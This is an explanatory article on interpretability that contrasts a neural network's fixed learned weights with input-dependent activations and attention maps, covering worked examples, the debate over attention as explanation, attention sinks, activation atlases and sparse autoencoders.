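# Visualizing a neural network's learned weights versus its activations and attention patterns

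## What is fixed in a network and what changes with the input

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers specify the order of these operations, but most of the numbers in them come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often draw pictures of what they find inside, which show two kinds of number. A weight, or parameter, is a number that training sets and that stays the same for every input afterward. An activation is a number that the network computes while processing a particular input.

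Learned weights and activations are easy to confuse. The best-known picture of a language model is a heat map of how strongly each word draws on the others. The numbers in it are activations, although most people call them "attention weights".

### Neurons and layers

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a separate learned weight, adds up the products (usually with one more learned number, the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. If a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, the input (3, 1) gives a total of 6 − 1 = 5, so the activation is 5. With the same weights, the input (1, 4) gives a total of 2 − 4 = −2, so the activation is 0.

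The individual products, 6 and −1 on the first input and 2 and −4 on the second, are the simplest kind of attribution. An attribution measures how much one part of the network contributed to another on a given input. It depends on an activation as well as a weight, so it changes with the input.

A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs. Its weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, and its activations form a vector that the next layer takes as input. Networks for images apply the same neurons at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the resulting activations as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, the third runs through the neurons, and each cell holds one activation, which is how strongly one neuron fires at one position. A larger photograph makes a larger cube, but the number of weights stays the same. In a lecture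 on visualizing networks, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show the first-layer weights of AlexNet, an influential image classifier. The layer has 64 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 23,232 weights, which stay the same for every photograph.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding is a lookup table with one learned vector for each token. At each position in the text, the token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, another learned matrix, the unembedding, converts the resulting vector into a score for each possible next token.

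MLP layers and attention layers alternate in between. MLP layers contain ordinary neurons and process each position separately. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much interpretability research, has a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons (Nanda, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*).

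A head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. At each position it multiplies the residual stream vector x by the first three to get a query (W_Q x), a key (W_K x) and a value (W_V x). To get a row of scores, it takes the dot product of one position's query with each position's key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so the shares are all positive and add up to one. These shares are the attention pattern. The head averages the values in proportion to the shares, multiplies the average by the output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at the position the query came from.

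Real models add a couple of refinements. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, divides each score by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key vector, because very large scores might leave the softmax with almost no gradient. GPT-2 and its successors also apply a mask, so that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

Everything in this procedure except the four matrices changes with the text. In GPT-2 small, the query matrix of one head has 64 × 768 = 49,152 entries however long the text is, but the head's attention pattern has 55 shares for a text of ten tokens and 5,050 for a text of a hundred. The notation table in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) labels the four matrices as parameters, and the queries, keys, values and attention pattern as activations. The same table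 shows that "embedding" is ambiguous, because the lookup table is a parameter, but many researchers also use the word for the vectors in the residual stream, which are activations.

### Why people call an activation a weight

The misleading term "weight" is also standard in technical papers. *Attention Is All You Need* describes the output of the softmax as "the weights on the values", which is correct in the sense of a weighted average. Nanda's glossary keeps the term but defines an attention weight as a scalar activation, one for each pair of positions. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) write the share of attention that token i gives to token j as α_ij(x), where x is the whole input, which makes the dependence on the input explicit.

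The name "attention weights" still has some justification, because once a head has computed its shares, they multiply the values just as a weight would. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which an attention-only transformer runs once to record all its attention patterns, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, with the frozen patterns as fixed coefficients. McCormick (2025) goes further and represents attention as a small feed-forward network, in which "pattern vectors" replace the input weights and "messages" replace the output weights. The corresponding vectors in an MLP layer are parameters, whereas a head computes its pattern vectors and messages from the input tokens, so they change with each text. From here on, "weight" on its own always means a parameter.

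### A head with two tokens

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show how weights and attention patterns are related. Let token a be the vector (1, 0) and token b the vector (0, 1). Ignoring scaling and the mask, suppose a head scores a querying token q against another token k by q·M·k, where M is the product of the query and key matrices. Let M = [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. Because each token vector has a single 1 and a single 0, each score is one entry of M, in the row for the querying token and the column for the token it is scored against. The score of a against b is therefore 2.

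On the input "a b", the query a scores 0 against itself and 2 against b. Since e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, its attention shares are 1/8.39 ≈ 0.12 for a and 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 for b. The query b scores 0 against both tokens, so each gets a share of 0.5. If the value and output matrices copy a token's vector, the head adds 0.12 × (1, 0) + 0.88 × (0, 1) = (0.12, 0.88) to the residual stream at the first position. This changes it from (1, 0) to (1.12, 0.88).

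On the input "a a", every score is the top-left entry of M, which is 0, so the pattern is uniform. The 2 is still in the matrix but does not affect the map. On "a a b" it affects the map again. The score of a against b is still 2, but the share that each a gives to b falls from 0.88 to 0.79 because the attention is divided among one more token.

Putting a 5 in the bottom-left corner gives M′ = [[0, 2], [5, 0]]. This head responds strongly when b is the query and a is present.

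| Input | Querying token | Shares under M | Shares under M′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | either a | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| a b | a | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| a b | b | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| b b | either b | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Someone who had only the map on "a a" could not tell the two heads apart, because they differ only when b is a query and there is an a for it to attend to. The map on "a a" is compatible with any matrix, since the two scores in each row are equal whatever the top-left entry is, and the softmax splits the attention evenly.

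The map on "a b" is more informative. It determines the difference between the two entries in each row of the matrix (2 in the top row, 0 in the bottom row, for M), but not the entries themselves. The matrix [[7, 9], [−3, −3]] produces the same maps as M on this and every other text in a and b, because adding a constant to all the scores in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. Two matrices can therefore look quite different when drawn and still behave identically. Elhage and colleagues run into this problem in trained models, where they find that entries for different queries are not comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

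Anyone who has M can work out the attention map for any text in a and b, but many different matrices could produce the same map. In a real model, a head beyond the first layer receives vectors that earlier layers have already altered. Its matrix determines how it responds to a given vector, but predicting its map also requires knowing which vectors it receives.

### The weights as a compiled program

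*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares studying a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which is machine code without the programmer's variable names and comments. The weights correspond to the instructions, and the neurons to the variables those instructions act on. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* adds that the architecture corresponds to the processor and the activations to the contents of memory. The activations on one sentence are therefore the values of the variables in one run, while the weights apply to every run, including those nobody has tried.

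Software engineers distinguish static analysis, which means reading the code, from dynamic analysis, which means observing it as it runs, often with a debugger. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda reports a conversation with the reverse engineer Itay Yona and applies the distinction to networks. Analyzing the weights is static, and analyzing the model on various inputs is dynamic. Yona combines the two when he studies software, first running it on many inputs to form a guess about it and then reading the part of the code that matters. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the analysis is purely static, because a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. The paper describes this task as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

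The comparison is mainly meant to convey that one set of instructions serves every run, and this is true of weights. Weights also get their meaning the way instructions do. As Olah points out, a line like y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are, and the same is true of a weight between two neurons. We could read the 2 in M only because a and b had names. A single run also seldom uses the whole program. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, observe that networks appear not to use all their parameters on every input. For instance, if a ReLU neuron's total is negative, the neuron outputs zero and has no effect on later computation. Similarly, the 2 in M had no effect when the input was "a a".

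The comparison does not hold for variables. Most bytes in a computer's memory stand for one thing, and a reverse engineer can usually work out where one variable ends and the next begins. Nanda considers this the big disanalogy, because finding the representations in a network is itself very hard. Researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations, such as "this patch contains a curve" or "this text is Python code". (Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give.) A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In superposition, a network stores more features than there are dimensions, so the features overlap. A weight attached to a polysemantic neuron has no single meaning, even though its value is known exactly.

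A network's weights also have no author, so Yona can't rely on one part of the craft, which is to think like the programmer and ask how a sensible person would have written the code.

### Three grades of dependence

Visualizations of neural networks differ in how much they depend on the input. Input-specific visualizations depend on the single input being processed. Others depend on a set of inputs that a researcher has chosen. Input-agnostic visualizations depend only on the network's parameters.

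| Picture | What it draws | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | One head's attention pattern on one text | One input |
| Attribution or saliency map | How much each part, or each pixel, contributed to a result | One input |
| Average attention pattern | The mean share over many texts | A set of inputs |
| Top examples | The inputs in a collection on which a neuron is most active | A set of inputs |
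| First-layer filters | The weights that multiply the pixels | Parameters alone |
| Matrix product, such as M | The combined effect of two or more weight matrices | Parameters alone |

The two-token head provides an example of each. Its map on "a a" belongs to the first grade, the average of its maps on "a a" and "a b" to the second, and M itself to the third. In that average, the first position's attention to the second is 0.69. That value occurs on neither input, and a different mix of texts would give a different average.

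Visualizing activations shows how a network handles a single input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares this to looking at one tree when you want a map of the forest. How much this limitation matters varies from case to case. Vig and Belinkov measured how far each head's attention in GPT-2 small departs from its own average over a large sample of Wikipedia sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. One head in layer 4, which attends almost entirely to the previous token, scored 0.004. An attention map from one sentence is therefore nearly as informative for that head as maps from thousands, though it took the large sample to establish this.

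Other behaviour is less uniform. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a standard test in which a model finishes a sentence about two people. If John and Mary go shopping and John hands the milk to somebody, the right next word is "Mary". The study traced the circuit, meaning the parts that produced the answer, separately for each prompt that three language models got right. It found no single circuit for the task, because the circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt and fell into clusters. A diagram drawn from one prompt would therefore have misdescribed the model on others, though one description might still cover a family of prompts.

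Pictures of features made by gradient ascent are hard to classify. To make one, a researcher starts from something like random noise and changes the pixels step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The procedure uses no photograph, so the picture doesn't show how the network responds to any particular one. But the network still has to run on the generated image, and a different starting point can lead to a different picture. These pictures are closest to the third grade. Voss and colleagues use them as automatic variable names, to label the two neurons that a weight connects.

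*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares a graph computed from the weights with a graph of what influenced what on the prompt "The team completed all", using the same features. The two graphs shared several strong links, but the prompt's graph also contained links that depended on the preceding words. One feature in layer 18 got a contribution of +60.67 directly from the token's embedding. The next largest, +8.39, came from a layer-0 feature that was also linked to it in the weights. A feature in layer 20 was harder to interpret from the weights. The tokens most strongly connected to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have nothing to do with what it responds to. The layer-18 feature is what activates it, and that connection is also extremely strong in the weights.

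## What an attention map shows about one input

The simplest attention map is a heat map, a grid with a row for each querying token and a column for each token it can attend to. Darker cells mark larger shares of attention. Researchers drew such grids for translation systems before the transformer existed. Transformers are harder to draw this way because they have many heads. BERT-Large, a 2018 language model from Google, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention patterns for every input.

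### Three views of the same numbers

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, an open-source tool that displays attention at three scales. The head view prints the text twice, in two columns, and links each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger shares of attention. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head, with one row per layer, so that a user can look for a distinctive shape and enlarge it. The neuron view shows the calculation for a single token, from its query vector and the other tokens' key vectors, through their entry-by-entry products and the resulting scores, to the attention shares. All three views show a single input, whereas *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys from many inputs together.

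An attention map records exactly where a head attended in one text. Vig uses these maps to look for gender bias in GPT-2. When "The doctor asked the nurse a question" was followed by a sentence starting with "She", the model wrote a continuation in which "she" was the nurse, but when the sentence started with "He", "he" was the doctor. Vig found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor". This is a good reason to suspect that the head causes the biased continuations, but showing that it does would require altering the head and checking whether the text changes.

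The neuron view can also show why a map looks as it does. In one head in layer 1 of GPT-2, attention decreases steadily with distance. The query vectors for all tokens after the first are almost the same, so the pattern can hardly depend on the words themselves. A few entries of the vectors account for most of the decrease, and Vig suggests that changing the weights behind those entries would alter its rate.

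### The dispute over explanation

Many researchers went further and read the maps as explanations. If a classifier labelled a film review negative and its attention was concentrated on the word "waste", they took "waste" to be the reason. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. This setup is much simpler than a transformer because each text has only one map, which is applied just before the final layer.

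Jain and Wallace argued that attention should meet two conditions if it is a faithful explanation, one that gives the actual reason for a prediction. It should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a different attention pattern should lead to a different prediction.

For the first condition, they used gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed slightly, and they also removed words one at a time. They compared each method's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews from the site IMDB and around 0.1 on the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Comparing attention with word removal gave similar results.

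For the second condition, they kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the shares. First they shuffled each text's shares 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often tiny even when one word had a very large share. Then they searched for the shares that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The search often came close to the largest difference mathematically possible. In one review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the score at 0.01 (strongly negative). There were exceptions. When the network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the disease.

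Such different patterns could give the same answer if the recurrent network had already encoded "this review is negative" in the vector of every word, because any weighted average of those vectors would then contain the same verdict. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this, and their results support it. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, τ rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports posts.

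In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention at least identifies the vectors that matter to the attention layer itself. They set some of the shares to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest share changed the decision for 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random other sentence changed it for 2% to 5%. Attention is better than chance at finding important sentences, but removing the top one usually leaves the decision unchanged. This is partly because a text can repeat the same evidence, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences.

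They also removed items from the top of a ranking downward until the decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of texts on which ranking by gradient required fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which ranking by attention did. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Transformers also mix information between words, so a line drawn to the word "waste" in layer 10 leads to the residual stream at that position, which may by then contain information from many other words.

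### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered attention patterns. A trained network computes its shares with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new shares separately for each text, so they had not shown that any working network would produce them. Many different sets of shares will give the same result, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and a two-class classifier reduces them all to a single number.

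Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained networks that give every word equal attention and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, with those of ordinary networks. The table shows these scores next to Jain and Wallace's correlations (a range covers the two classes).

| Task | τ with gradients, BiLSTM | τ with gradients, words processed separately | F1, learned attention | F1, equal shares |
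|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Sentiment of IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.775 | 0.706 |

The correlation is lowest for the sports posts, where learned attention hardly improved the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news tasks for this reason, since attention should not be expected to explain the output of a network that doesn't need it. The correlations are higher but still modest on the two medical tasks, where attention helps most.

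They then built a fairer adversary by training a whole new network to give the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This worked, though it changed attention less than the search on single texts had. On IMDB, the new network scored 0.906, as good as the original, with an average difference in attention of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same procedure on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the procedure failed to produce different attention on those tasks. Attention may therefore be easy to manipulate partly because the classification tasks are simple.

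In a last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the shares to a small network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.404 with equal shares, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.753 with the BiLSTM's shares and only 0.503 with an adversary's. The learned shares evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But the test leaves open whether the BiLSTM itself reached its prediction because of those words, which a faithful explanation would have to establish.

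The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace used "explanation" to mean the reason behind a prediction, and thought that two incompatible maps could not both give it. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that people also use the word for a rationale that a human reader finds plausible. A prediction can have several explanations in this sense, so a second map doesn't discredit the first. They agreed, however, that anyone looking for the one faithful account should be cautious, because their own experiments had confirmed that alternative attention patterns exist. Studying how a network works requires a faithful account, and an attention map alone isn't enough to provide one.

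### Large shares that carry little

An attention map leaves out half of what a head does. The queries and keys determine the shares, but what arrives at the querying position also depends on the value and output matrices, which play no part in the map. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),

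where α_ij is the share that position i gives to position j, and f(x_j) is the vector at position j after multiplication by the value and output matrices (plus a bias). The contribution of position j is the whole product, so its size is the share times the length of f(x_j).

In the two-token head from the previous section, the first position's attention weights on "a b" were 0.12 for a and 0.88 for b. Suppose the head's value and output matrices still copy a as (1, 0) but shrink b to (0, 0.05). The attention map stays the same, but b now contributes a vector of length 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.044, while a contributes one of length 0.12. Measured by length, almost three quarters of what the head adds comes from a, even though its line on the map is fainter.

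Kobayashi and colleagues found this when they ran the smaller version of BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Many heads give very large shares of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the token's vectors f(x) tend to be short where those shares are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. BERT also gives common words like "the" less weight by making their vectors shorter, which an attention map can't show. Across the vocabulary, a word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector (rarer words had longer ones) but only 0.06 with its share of attention.

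In a German-to-English translation model, multiplying attention shares by vector lengths also matched source words to their translations more accurately than shares alone. Length is still an incomplete measure, because a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses, and two long vectors may cancel each other out.

### Attention sinks

The same thing happens on a larger scale in models that generate text. Vig and Belinkov found that, on average, 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small goes to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads more than 97%. They called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis, because tokens seemed to attend to the first one when there was nothing relevant to attend to. Researchers now call a token that receives attention this way an attention sink.

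A head must always attend to something, since the softmax makes its attention shares add up to one. But it can output almost nothing by attending mostly to a token with a very short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains this by noting that the length of a weighted average of vectors can't exceed the weighted average of their lengths. If 97% of a head's attention goes to a value vector of length 0.01 and the other 3% to vectors of length 1, the average has length at most 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.04. The head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream, leaving the attending token's vector nearly unchanged.

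*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are short as well, which on its own would make its attention scores small. The scores are high because a dot product also depends on the angle between the two vectors, and the first token's keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. In effect, the keys act as a constant bias toward the first position.

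More recent work has looked for the cause of sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks are useful to a model, and shows that context length, depth and the way developers pack texts together for training all influence them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) traces them to the averaging of value vectors. Averaging many vectors evens out their differences, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector keeps a higher variance. A few very active neurons in the MLP layers then amplify this difference in variance. Li and colleagues could create a sink at any position they chose by changing the mask or raising the variance of a token's vector.

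The solid stripe down the first column, the most conspicuous feature of many maps, is therefore mostly a product of the architecture and reveals little about the text. Removing the first token's share before drawing the map, as Vig and Belinkov did for their statistics, makes the rest easier to see. The share is still informative in one respect, because a head that puts 97% of its attention on a sink is probably inactive on that input.

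### Where the question stands

Nobody has revived the strong claim for raw attention maps. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how far people can trust transformers, describes a continuing debate about whether attention reveals causes and notes that engineers still use the maps widely for debugging. It also covers three alternatives. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the top layer. Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between two points. Both track a model's predictions better than raw attention does, but they start from the same attention weights and so also omit the value vectors. Relevance propagation works backward from a particular output through the other parts of the network as well as attention. In images with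 two dogs of different breeds, it can highlight the dog whose breed the model is naming, whereas rollout tends to highlight both.

An attention map may reveal little about success and failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that is told not to use a certain word but sometimes uses it anyway. In the cases where the pull toward the word was strongest, the mention of the forbidden word got 1.1% of the attention at the moment of decision in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" got 0.6% in both. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a single head. Still, the paper concludes, in line with the earlier evidence, that attention is a routing signal and that knowing where information comes from doesn't settle how the model uses it.

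### Replacing attention with a constant

If attention maps show how a model handles a particular input, the model should perform worse when every input gets the same map. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, using BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices over many unlabelled texts and replaced the computed pattern with this fixed average. They then trained a small classifier on the model's outputs, without changing the model's own weights, and compared the scores on six language tasks.

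When every head's attention pattern was replaced with its average over a set of texts, performance fell by only 8% on average. Replacing just the half of the heads that a preliminary training run had picked out as least dependent on the input caused little or no loss, and in a few cases the score went up. The averages were simple. In about 90% of them, tokens mostly attended to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their attention on BERT's special marker tokens. The averages also hardly depended on the texts used to compute them, since averages from a different dataset worked just as well.

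The 8% hides large differences between tasks, as the scores for the smaller RoBERTa show.

| Task | Original attention | Constant average | Attention set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

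Constant attention works much better than none, so the heads are useful even when their patterns are the same for every input. Passing information between neighbouring tokens is nearly enough for finding names. Judging grammar requires more, because a verb may have to agree with a subject whose position varies between sentences.

Two further results weigh against concluding from the experiment that attention patterns don't matter. The models lost considerably more performance at predicting masked words, the task they had trained on. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialization, and a model trained on a different task did lose less, but it was also much worse at predicting masked words to begin with. Better models also lost more. All the models were encoders, which read a finished text and do not generate one. A current chatbot could not use a fixed map to copy a name from somewhere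 in a long prompt, because the map would be set before the name's position was known.

The experiment separates two kinds of attention head that look alike on a single map. Some heads, like the previous-token head in GPT-2 small, produce almost the same map on every text. Such a map is technically an activation, but it behaves like a parameter, showing something about the head and almost nothing about the sentence. Other heads produce maps that change with the words, and only these maps show something specific to the input.

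### Context as a temporary weight matrix

Some heads thus have activations that barely change. Linear attention, a variant of attention without the softmax, raises the opposite problem, because there the context itself can be written as a weight matrix. Without the softmax, a head multiplies each value vector v_j by the plain dot product of its key k_j with the query q. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, rearrange the sum:

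y = Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q = Wq.

Here v_j k_jᵀ is an outer product, a matrix containing every product of an entry of v_j with an entry of k_j. Suppose the context has two tokens, one with key (1, 0) and value (3, 1), the other with key (0, 1) and value (0, 2). Adding the two outer products gives W = [[3, 0], [1, 2]]. The head can then compute its output for any query from W, without going back to the tokens. The query (1, 0) retrieves the first value, since W(1, 0) = (3, 1), and the query (0.5, 0.5) retrieves the average of the two values, (1.5, 1.5).

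Schlag and colleagues connect this to an idea from the early 1990s, in which one network with "slow" weights, set by training, continually writes the "fast" weights of another. In linear attention, the query, key and value matrices are the slow weights and W holds the fast ones. W has a fixed size, so its capacity is limited. It can store associations without mixing them only if their keys are at right angles, and vectors with two entries allow just two such keys. A third token's key in the example could not be at right angles to both of the others, so some queries would retrieve a blend of values. Ordinary attention avoids this by storing every key and value separately, but its memory grows with the text.

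Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extend the idea to ordinary transformers. Their subject is in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a new pattern from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let A be the attention layer's output for the last token without the context, and A + δ its output with the context. They show that the MLP would respond in exactly the same way if the context were missing and W had changed by

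ΔW = (Wδ)Aᵀ / ‖A‖².

The proof is one line. Multiplying ΔW by A gives Wδ, because AᵀA equals ‖A‖², so (W + ΔW)A = W(A + δ). For instance, let W = [[1, 1], [0, 3]], A = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 2). With the context, the MLP computes W(1, 2) = (3, 6). The formula gives ΔW = [[2, 0], [6, 0]], and the altered matrix [[3, 1], [6, 3]] turns (1, 0) into (3, 6) as well. The update has rank one, which means that its columns are all multiples of a single vector, and it is the smallest change that has this effect. (Real transformers also have the residual stream, which requires an additional change to a vector.)

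Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of such updates, and Dherin and colleagues show that this series has the form of gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks. They caution that this is partly algebra, because any series of additions can be written that way. The result is more substantial for linear attention with suitably chosen weights, where reading a prompt of worked examples is exactly equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the errors in those examples.

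Weights can be distinguished from activations by whether they stay the same for every input, though these results do blur the distinction if a weight is anything that multiplies a vector. The fast matrix W in linear attention changes with the input, since the model builds it from the current text. ΔW is even less like a parameter. It depends on the last token as well as the context, and the model never computes it, because it only describes an equivalent calculation. A drawing of either matrix would be specific to one input, just like an attention map. The slow weights determine how any text becomes a temporary matrix, and they are the same before and after the model reads it.

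## What activations from many inputs reveal and miss

Researchers can run a network on thousands or millions of inputs and study the activations together. The methods range from simple lists of examples to auxiliary networks trained on the activations. They all reveal more than a map from one input does, but the results depend on which inputs the researcher chose.

### Top examples

The simplest method is to examine one neuron at a time. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of inputs, records the neuron's activation on each one, and displays the inputs with the highest activations. If the top twenty images all show cars, the neuron probably detects cars. A single activation would not be enough to support even this provisional interpretation.

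A neuron is harder to name when the inputs that activate it most look unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, now thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Inputs that leave a neuron inactive can be as informative as those that activate it most, but a list of top examples omits them.

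It also omits the many inputs on which the neuron is weakly active. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a language-model neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool found several "unrelated jobs" for this neuron. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text.

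### Maps of many activations

An activation atlas shows combinations of neurons that are active together on real photographs, which lists of top examples for separate neurons can't do. To build one, researchers ran an image classifier on a million photographs and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. An algorithm arranged the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and the researchers divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the vectors and used gradient ascent to generate an image that produces an activation similar to the average.

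*AttentionViz* does something similar for attention heads. It runs a language model on 200 sentences, which gives each head about 10,000 query and key vectors, and plots them all in one picture. Ideally, a query would lie close to the keys it attends to, but the raw queries and keys often form two separate clouds. The tool therefore makes two adjustments that leave every attention pattern unchanged. It adds the same vector v to every key, which adds q·v to all the scores of a query q and so doesn't change the softmax output. It also multiplies all queries by a number c and divides all keys by c, so their dot products stay the same. On one set of sentences, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2 (at −1, closer pairs would always have larger dot products).

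With some practice, a user can recognize certain kinds of head from the shape of the plot. In BERT, one spiral belonged to a head that attends to the next token. The shapes were mostly the same across datasets, which suggests that they reflect the head more than the text. But one shape, a layered "sandwich", appeared only with pairs of sentences written to test whether one follows from the other, so plotting only ordinary sentences from Wikipedia would not have revealed it. These heads attend most to the start, middle and end of the text, perhaps because they distinguish the two sentences.

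### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An atlas reduces activations from hundreds of dimensions to two, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to one feature, even where the neurons are polysemantic.

An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer, whose units are called latents. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text and stores the activation vectors from one layer. The encoder multiplies each vector x by a matrix and adds a bias to get one number per latent. A common version keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each latent also has a direction in the layer's activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its number and sums the results to approximate x. Training adjusts the encoder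 and decoder to minimize the squared error of this approximation. Afterward, the researcher names each latent based on the texts on which it is most active.

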